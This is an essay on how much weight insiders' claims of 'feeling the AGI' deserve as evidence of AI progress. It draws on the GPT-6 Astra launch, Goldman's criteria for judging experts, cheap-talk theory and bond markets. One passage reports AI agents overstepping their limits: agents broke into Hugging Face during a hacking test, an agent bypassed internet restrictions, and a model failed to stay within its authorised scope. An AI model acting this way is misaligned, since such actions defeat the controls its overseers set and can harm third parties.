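# Insider Sentiment as Evidence of AI Progress, and What Would Count as a Test of Artificial General Intelligence

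## What people mean by "feeling the AGI", and by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The leading AI companies have all said their goal is to build one. For some years, their employees have talked about "feeling the AGI", which means sensing, from building and using the models, that such a system is close. On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, introduced reporters to a new model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

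Brockman did not say which definition of AGI he was using. When reporters asked whether Astra was the arrival of AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In the Guardian's report, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva ran as *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he points to models that solve century-old mathematical problems and that people can also use in their own lives. In Fortune (2026), he treats Astra's ability to use a screen, mouse and keyboard much as a person does as a possible start of the era. These reasons don't amount to a test, because he named no set of tasks,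 no pass mark and no one to judge the results. He also left the verdict to the future, saying that in a couple of years people might look back and date AGI to about now.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model is the world's most intelligent and aligned, with several near-perfect scores, but it does not declare that Astra is AGI, as Goldstuck noted in *AI is now superior to humans*. The press did not always distinguish the president's personal view from the company's announcement. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, told VentureBeat's readers that the company itself thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. The technology writer Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, predicted that every headline would be the quote "Welcome to the AGI era", and VentureBeat and Axios both used it.

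Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated the OpenAI team. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*. Since he accepted any of three models as the starting point, no particular result of Astra's can have decided the matter. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He gave no definition of AGI in the September post. The first time, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he used a modest one, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building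 Nvidia at zero.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sounded quite different only days before the launch, when an interviewer on the Sources podcast asked how he was feeling about AGI. He said it was at best "a very poorly defined term", and that he had been going to say it was "like an irrelevant marketing term". (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* and Information Age both left out "I was going to say", which makes the remark firmer than it was.) He had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and said on a later podcast that "we never defined that" (Windows Central). Altman and Brockman do not really contradict each other, because if the word is as loose as Altman says, people can offer little more than a personal belief.

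### Where the phrase comes from

Accounts of "feel the AGI" usually trace the phrase to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and for years its chief scientist. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who spoke to OpenAI staff for The Atlantic in November 2023, reported that he constantly repeated the phrase and led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. Hao's later book on the company, *Empire of AI*, draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) recounts that in 2023 Sutskever told his team they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and assured them that entering it would be optional. A researcher who was there told Hao that some people, including Sutskever, believed building AGI would bring about "literally a rapture." Brockman's "spiritual concept" therefore had some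 history at OpenAI.

The chant "Feel the AGI" is an instruction to take the goal seriously and believe in it. Someone who says "I am feeling the AGI" is reporting a feeling and inviting the listener to treat it as a measurement. Journalists mostly took up the second form. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote a column in March 2025 on why he was feeling it. A San Francisco newsletter writer, in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, had heard the phrase as an instruction, one of the "vague mantras" that she spent two years trying to shut out. After working through the history of the word, she concluded that AGI makes more sense as a matter of faith, field-building and signalling to one's group than as a technical milestone. If she is even half right, some statements that sound like observations are signals of group membership.

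Some of this sentiment, though, rests on evidence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the Astra announcement, Brockman remembered "just feeling the reality of it" in the first week after GPT-4 came out of training in 2022. The model would give a pretty sensible answer to any question, and it had scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement biology exam taken by American school students. He also said that whenever a new model appears, OpenAI staff see only the flaws of the old one. This misled him about GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first ChatGPT, which he did not expect the public to love, partly because the company had been paying about 200 testers to use it. So insiders are at least partly feeling the improvement over the last model, which can be large whether AGI is two years off or thirty.

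### What the word has meant

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on only after 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg (who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory) arrived at it independently; jasmi.news credits them with coining it. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small research community. He meant, loosely, systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied settings, and could learn to solve problems nobody had known about when the systems were built. He contrasted these with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays backgammon. Matching humans was not really the goal, and Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

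Musser's article, published two weeks after the Astra launch, shows how far the meaning of AGI has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now use the term to mean superhuman intelligence, consciousness, or a soul. He treats generality and level as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, because there was no fixed limit to what people could ask of them. By that definition AGI already exists, and he and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds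 that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell questions the word "general" itself. On Science Friday she said that humans have specific kinds of intelligence, which are good for the environments they live in but not for everything.

All of them have much the same models in front of them.

The two most common definitions of AGI are the one at the head of this section, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and the one in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Altman's "we never defined that" is therefore not quite right, but OpenAI did not publish with the Charter a way to tell when a system has met its definition.

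A system could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other, though people often quote them as if they were the same. Suppose a company builds a system that runs in a data centre and has no body. It can do anything a person does by thinking, such as writing a proof, drafting a lease, planning a lesson or following the rules of an unfamiliar card game, about as well as a capable adult. That is AGI by the first definition, but probably not by the Charter's. A great deal of paid work is physical, such as wiring a house, turning a patient in bed or cooking for forty people, and the system can't do it. Even at desk work it only equals people, while the Charter requires it to outperform them. A different system, one that includes robots, might meet the Charter's definition but not the first. It could take over most paid work, because most paid work is repetitive, and still be very bad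 at an unfamiliar card game.

Brockman has used his own version. In the spring of 2026 he predicted AI that could handle almost any intellectual task involving a computer. This standard leaves out the physical work covered by the Charter and any thinking done away from a screen. It is also the standard that Astra, which OpenAI markets for its computer use, has the best chance of meeting.

### Fast, near and here

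Insiders tend to conflate three claims: that AI is improving quickly, that AGI is near, and that AGI is already here. In his post, Huang went directly from the first claim ("ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years") to the third in two lines.

Neither inference is safe. You can use the speed of progress to estimate when AGI will arrive only if you know how much progress is still needed, and that depends on the definition. In Bach's view, the missing ability is learning a lot from a little. Scores could rise every month for years, with ever more data and computing power, without closing that gap. In Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI has existed since the first language models, however fast or slow progress has been since. A person can believe any one of the three claims and doubt the other two.

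Brockman's statements in 2026 shifted in the same way. In the spring he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the argument over how far text models could go was settled, and "it is going to go to AGI". He also put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. By September he considered AGI achieved. Astra may have covered the last 20 or 30 per cent, or the definition or the mood may have changed. He never said what the percentages measured, so nobody outside can tell, and it isn't clear that he could either.

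### Words for testing

To measure AI progress rather than rely on impressions, people usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. One benchmark that OpenAI cited at the launch, Agents' Last Exam, consists of complex professional tasks in real software. Astra scored 59.3%, and the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6%.

A model's test score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

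A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. OpenAI said that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to do a job search that would take a human five hours. To turn the five-hour figure into a baseline, somebody would have to say which people it describes, how many of them there were, and whether their searches were any better than Astra's.

AI ability is also jagged, meaning very uneven, with strength on some hard tasks and weakness on some easy ones. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, has said that the best language models solve complex mathematical problems but also stumble on "some very dumb problems". Brockman accepts this and expects AGI itself to be jagged. Jaggedness complicates both definitions because an average score can hide weaknesses, and words like "most" and "almost all" don't specify how many weaknesses are too many.

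None of these terms settles whether a test measures the right thing. One of the experts whom Information Age consulted after the launch said AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem." A high score shows that a system is good at the benchmark. Concluding that the system has general intelligence also requires a definition of general intelligence and an argument that the benchmark captures it. According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, similarly replied to Huang and Brockman that a claim this large needs a clear definition and convincing evidence that the system meets it.

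Some people inside AI companies say that they feel AGI coming. How much this is worth as evidence of progress depends on what would count as a test that AGI had come. We learn whether to trust a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained when she said it would, which we can do because everyone agrees on what rain is. Nobody can yet keep that kind of tally for AGI, because there is no agreed test. Someone who felt in 2023 that AGI was two years away can say today that he was right, that he was slightly early, or that it came unnoticed, and we have no way to hold him to any of these answers. His claims about the speed of progress are easier to check, since they concern particular models, dates and tasks.

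## When an insider's word counts as evidence

People who work at AI companies use models months before the public can. They know how many training runs failed before one became a product, and whether a test score rose because the model improved generally or because of a fix aimed at that test. They also follow internal measurements from month to month, so they can notice early when progress speeds up or slows down. Greg Brockman felt "the reality" of GPT-4 in 2022, but the public could not use the model until March 2023. Anyone who heard him say so at the time and believed him knew more about the near future of AI than almost everyone else.

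In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. He has some reason to believe the description until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Insiders are among the few people who can observe unreleased models, so it would be silly to dismiss them just for being insiders. But they can only observe models that already exist. An insider who says "The new model fixes bugs that the old one couldn't" is reporting something they have seen, while one who says "AGI is two years away" is guessing about models that don't exist yet.

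### How far a witness should move you

Testimony supports a claim only so far as people would be likelier to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, you multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

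Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some company will build AGI within three years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An employee of an AI company then tells you that she can feel it coming. If AGI will be built in that time, the probability that she would talk like this is 0.9. If it won't, the probability is still 0.6, because she would probably be excited about her work anyway. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and your estimate only from 20% to 27%. If she would talk this way with probability 0.85 even when AGI is decades off, the ratio falls to 1.06 and your estimate rises only to about 21%.

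Now suppose that nine of her colleagues agree with her. If the ten witnesses are independent, you multiply by 1.5 ten times, which comes to about 58, and your estimate rises to about 94%. Hardly anyone would become that sure after meeting ten enthusiasts at a party, and they would be right not to, because the ten are not independent. They use the same models, read the same internal messages and have lunch together. A rough correction from survey statistics treats n witnesses whose views correlate at ρ as equivalent to

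n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten witnesses and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2 witnesses, and your estimate rises only to about 29%. Finding more employees to ask would hardly help, since at that correlation even a thousand of them count for less than 1.25 witnesses. The formula is about the precision of averages, so it is only an approximation when you apply it to testimony, but it gives a fair idea of how little a crowd can add.

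Goldman makes the point more exactly. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Their joint likelihood ratio is

[P(X believes H, if H) / P(X believes H, if not H)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H) / P(Y believes H, if X does and not H)]

The left-hand fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds to it. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if she agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y only adds something if she is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. She might have run her own experiments, for example, or tried hard to refute X's reasons and failed. So it helps to ask an enthusiastic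 engineer how she came to her view, and whether she would have noticed if her boss had been mistaken.

A habitual optimist's doubt can change your estimate more than her enthusiasm. In the example, the employee expresses doubt with probability 0.1 if AGI is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. Her doubt therefore has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers your estimate from 20% to about 6%. That fourteen-point change is twice what her enthusiasm could produce, because you expected the enthusiasm and had already allowed for it. For a sceptic, enthusiasm is the stronger evidence. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, says that making language models bigger will not be enough to reach human-level AI. He was also an insider, but he was a well-known doubter, so one more doubt from him was weak evidence. If he changed his mind, that would be stronger evidence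 than a dozen launch-day announcements from OpenAI.

### Why insiders tend to agree

People choose their employers partly by what they already believe. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and its risks at Cambridge, told Barfield that someone who is very optimistic about present techniques is probably more likely to join a company that is investing heavily in them. If so, much of the enthusiasm at AI companies predates employees' access to unreleased models. In the example, this self-selection raises the 0.6 probability of hearing enthusiasm even if the claim is false, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

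Self-selection affects academics as well. Barfield cites an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, conducted well before the models of 2026, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher who thinks the companies are on the wrong track has a good reason to stay at a university. The disagreement between academics and insiders therefore doesn't show that either group has better evidence.

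Once people join an AI company, they mostly hear from other insiders. Even agreement between rival companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and researchers still move between the two and bring their opinions with them.

Agreement can also build up from very little evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an informational cascade. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what the earlier people decided, but not why. If the first two decide in favour, the third has reason to join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two apparent pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so from the third person on, no decision adds new information.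 Suppose each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time. Then both of the first two will be misled 9% of the time, and a thousand sensible people may follow them. Engineers at an AI company can do better, because they can show each other their evidence and argue about it. Outsiders mostly hear only the conclusions, so they often can't tell whether the engineers did this.

Many insiders also own shares or options in their companies, which are worth more if investors think that AGI is close. This can matter even if they don't lie. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which looked at published research on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may come from which drugs the companies chose to study, and most of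 the researchers were presumably sincere. Either way, a reader learns little from a favourable study that a drug company paid for, and much more from an unfavourable one.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* reviews evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

### Five ways to choose between experts

When two experts disagree, a novice can't settle the matter by checking their work. Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified evaluators rate them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

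A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true. Goldman thinks she can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other never does, and can take this as a sign of greater expertise. He warns that quickness and polish are a poor guide, because debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn them. AI insiders are harder to judge this way because much of their evidence is confidential. "If you had seen what I have seen" may be true, but nobody can rebut it, so the lack of a rebuttal isn't a sign of expertise. After the Astra launch, Gary Marcus asked for a clear definition of AGI and evidence that the system met it. He did better on this criterion than Brockman, who had left users to decide whether the system was AGI.

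The number of people who agree is useful evidence only if they formed their views independently. Goldman remarks that creationism wouldn't be more credible even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists. For AI, agreement among three people with different employers, methods and interests (say a researcher at a rival company, an academic who tests models and a customer who pays for one) could be stronger evidence than agreement among a whole floor of one company's engineers.

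Many insiders have excellent credentials, but the credentials are for building models. On Goldman's account, an expert has many true beliefs about a domain and can use them to answer new questions in it. Predicting when machines will match people at nearly everything is a different domain from training language models, if it is a domain at all, and no university gives degrees in it. Prizes don't help much either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about the dangers of powerful AI, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, who disagrees with them.

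Goldman says that a novice may reasonably prefer the expert with less reason to distort the truth, unless the difference is negligible. An academic critic has a reputation to defend and may have a book to sell, but these are much weaker sources of bias than having a large part of one's wealth in a single company's shares.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can check one even though she doesn't know the right answers herself, because a question that is hard now can be easy later. In 2001 only astronomers could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. The dates of some insiders' forecasts about AI have already passed, so these can be checked in the same way. But a novice can only check forecasts of things an ordinary person can recognise when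 they happen, such as a model passing a named exam, and "AGI by 2027" is not yet a forecast of that kind.

All five criteria take some skill to apply. A person who knows nothing about AI may not realise that an objection has gone unanswered, or that two apparently independent experts once shared an office.

### The certainty trough

The people closest to a technology can be less confident in it than people slightly further away. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them and had doubts about them. People who disliked the missiles, or who backed a rival weapon such as the bomber, also doubted the figures. The most confident people were committed to the missile programme and relied on the figures, but had not produced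 them. Uncertainty plotted against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

If AI works the same way, the most confident claims about AGI should come from executives, investors and suppliers, and the people who run the experiments should hedge more. Jensen Huang fits the trough well, since he sells the chips but doesn't train the leading models. Andrej Karpathy, who has trained such models, talks about their "very dumb problems". Brockman fits less well, since he is an engineer as well as an executive.

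Working closely with an AI model differs from working closely with a missile in two ways. MacKenzie's engineers doubted a number they had produced themselves, whereas AGI has no agreed number for its builders to doubt. And many AI researchers joined their companies because they already believed in the goal, so they may well be more certain than missile engineers were. A handful of quotations can't settle whether the trough exists in AI. But when someone one step removed from the experiments makes a confident claim, it is still useful to ask who did the measuring and whether that person is equally confident.

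### Talk and conduct

A speaker loses nothing by saying that AGI is near. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a listener can learn from them. Suppose progress towards AGI lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. An insider knows the true value but wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 higher, and they know this. If she names an exact figure, they will subtract something for exaggeration, so she will exaggerate more, and exact figures soon mean nothing. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, she can credibly convey at most whether the value is below or above 0.3. If she wants to add 0.25 or more, she can't credibly convey anything.

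In real life, people have reputations and can sometimes check claims afterwards, so talk can be more informative than this. But actions that require insiders to give something up are better evidence, though we also need to consider which claim each action supports. "AGI is near" and "these systems are hazardous" are separate claims. A program that can break into computers is hazardous even if it can't plan a lesson or follow the rules of a card game.

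Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, gave up his equity in the company to leave. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model). He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before their stock vests. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he spent all three years at "the lab", which makes him sound much better informed about Anthropic than he was.

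Someone who thought the danger was hype, or who wanted to talk up Anthropic's value, would have waited two more months, so Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. It was not purely a sacrifice, because the attention he received also has some value. Mint put the number of views of his post at more than 125 million.

But a sincere person can be wrong. If 90 in 100 researchers like Coxon would sincerely expect superhuman AI soon when it really is coming, and 60 in 100 would sincerely expect it when it isn't, then even perfect proof of sincerity leaves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For stronger evidence, we would need Coxon to tell us something he had seen. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026), the journalist Alex Shultz complains that none of the interviews made clear how much Coxon knew about Anthropic's inner workings, and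 asks for harder evidence. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure of the race would lead to.

Coxon mostly reported what his colleagues believed. He said he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* recounts. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He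 put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so his reply is useful confirmation of the mood there. It isn't an independent check on the technology, because he and Coxon had many of the same colleagues and much of the same evidence.

Both men think today's models pose little or no risk of extinction. In NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger says he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon's resignation therefore has more to do with the AI he expects in the future than with any danger from present models. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2060 would probably not have left two months before his shares vested. His resignation is strong evidence that at least one well-placed researcher believes superhuman AI is near, but weak evidence that the belief is correct.

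In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter takes less sacrifice than resigning, because it doesn't by itself cost anyone a salary or shares, although it may annoy an employer. People also often sign after seeing which colleagues already have, so the letter represents far fewer independent judgements than it has names. A wish for a slower pace is also consistent with either claim, since someone may want to slow down because AGI is close, or because the existing systems already misbehave and nobody has had time to fix them.

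OpenAI's pauses are clearer evidence of danger. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. It paused training again in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

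These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably lost it sales, so mood is unlikely to explain them. But a company whose software has attacked another company has good reasons to stop, including legal ones, whether AGI is two years away or thirty. The likelihood ratio is high for "these systems are hazardous" but close to 1 for "AGI is near." The trouble with GPT-6.1 may even count slightly against it as a general worker, since people lose jobs for ignoring the limits of their authority.

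These warnings can also be read as advertising. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that have to pay off. He paraphrased their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". This suspicion seems fair when an executive gives a warning and then goes on selling. It can even apply to a shelved release, since a model that is too powerful to sell may impress investors, though that would be an expensive way to impress them. It fits Coxon poorly, because he had no Anthropic shares to promote and told people that his former employers were irresponsible. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say so too, so his unvested shares are better evidence.

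If Coxon is right that executives play down their fears in public, their statements could be biased in either direction. They want investors to think AGI is close and regulators to stay calm, and an outsider doesn't know which audience a given statement was for.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have beliefs about AI as well, and they lose money when they are wrong. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out what those beliefs are. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarcer and real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. In simplified form:

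real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (expected growth ÷ σ)

Here σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. So the method doesn't require knowing whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. Real interest rates on bonds of 30 to 50 years were low, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

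*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) defines transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters from 89 countries, the paper finds that real interest rates rise by about half a percentage point when expected growth rises by one point. If that relationship held, investors who expected growth to go from 3% to 30% for the life of a bond would want a real rate about 13 points higher. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and growth explained only a small part of the changes in rates, as the paper acknowledges.

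Real rates have not risen by anything close to 13 points. Costa (2026), in *Macro Update*, put the American ten-year real rate at about 2.4% in July, its highest in more than two years. Even this modest rise has other likely causes. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps after the American tariff announcements and after the start of the war with Iran, and Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the rise to government borrowing and a loss of confidence in policy.

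*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to lower interest rates, whereas the theory of Chow and colleagues implies that it should raise them.

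In the simplest economic model, the result would mean that an average release made investors expect slightly lower growth, or made an extreme outcome (extinction, or an end to scarcity) seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. The newly rich may save more. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer and lowering yields. It may also matter who owns the technology. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release models that anyone can download. Thirty dates is also a small sample, and some results lose significance if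 you leave out two or three of them.

Economists also disagree about which way rates should move. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, expects a sharp rise, because people would rush to build up wealth before AI arrives if their share of the gains depended on it. In a 2026 model that Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Maresca, AI raises growth but lowers the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings new kinds of goods, people may want money in the future as much as they do now, and so keep saving. People convinced that AGI is close can also make more money from AI shares than from betting against government bonds, so few of them may be trading in ways that correct the bond market.

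Share prices are an even worse guide, as Chow and colleagues explain. Extinction would make shares worthless. Profits may go to companies that aren't publicly traded, a government might seize them, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of whatever was left.

Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth in the next decade or two. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a system might do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can while building permits, electricity and people's habits hold economic growth to 4% a year. Investors could believe everything Brockman said in September and still have no reason to sell their bonds.

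## How reporters have used conversations with insiders

Most people never meet an insider, so they learn about the mood inside AI companies from journalists, who decide whom to talk to, how much of a conversation to print and whether to name the speaker. If the speaker is anonymous, readers can't check how that person came to believe that AGI is close, or how many shares they own.

### "Person after person"

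In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, with Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Klein said that "person after person" had been coming to him to say that AGI was about to happen. According to the episode's description, these people worked in AI labs, followed the labs' work as researchers, or had served in the White House. Many had been calling him over a couple of months to tell him that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term.

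Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has no reason to call a columnist about it. The people who contacted Klein were those who thought the matter was urgent, so he would probably have heard much the same thing whether or not AGI was close. Buchanan was one of them. Klein chose to interview him partly because he had no connection to an AI lab, which does remove one source of bias. But Buchanan was also campaigning for the view Klein was asking about. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen.

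Klein also drew on his own use of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from web searches. He asked it for a report on the tension between Madison's constitutional system and today's polarised parties, and judged the result at least as good as the median report his own teams could have produced within days. Any subscriber could repeat that experiment, which makes it more useful to a reader than the phone calls. But Max Read, a journalist and technology critic, quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's warning that the report format looks authoritative and that people underestimate how hard it is to check ten pages.

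The callers' prediction can't be proven wrong until Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even then, people may disagree about whether it came true, because they may define AGI differently. The episode's description defines it as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, while Buchanan's definition only requires it to do those tasks. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus liked much of the episode and agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but thought Klein was too certain that it was imminent.

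Ten days later Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, published *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.* A few months earlier he had posted that twice in one month, people at parties had asked him whether he was feeling it. The first reason he gives is that insiders are alarmed. He says he takes their alarm seriously because when he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that the apps might cause chaos. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't work for the AI companies, are worried too.

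Roose's other reasons don't depend on knowing anyone. Models that struggled with arithmetic in 2022 were reaching medal-level scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also made things up less often, and researchers were having to write harder tests for them. This is good evidence that AI was improving quickly but much weaker evidence that AGI was near, and for that claim Roose relied more heavily on insiders.

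Roose also forecast that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman may have fulfilled this forecast at the Astra briefing. If a president's personal belief counts, the forecast came true more than a year before the end of 2027. If only an official company statement counts, it remains open until then. Roose also predicted that people would argue about definitions when the claim came, and they did. His forecast shows that he understands the industry, but a company can claim to have AGI at any time, so the forecast would be just as accurate if the technology fell well short.

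He is writing a book on the race to build AGI, according to jasmi.news' *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, whose author is helping him with it. The book would probably sell better if AGI were close, so he has a mild financial interest of his own.

### "Jazzed and spooked"

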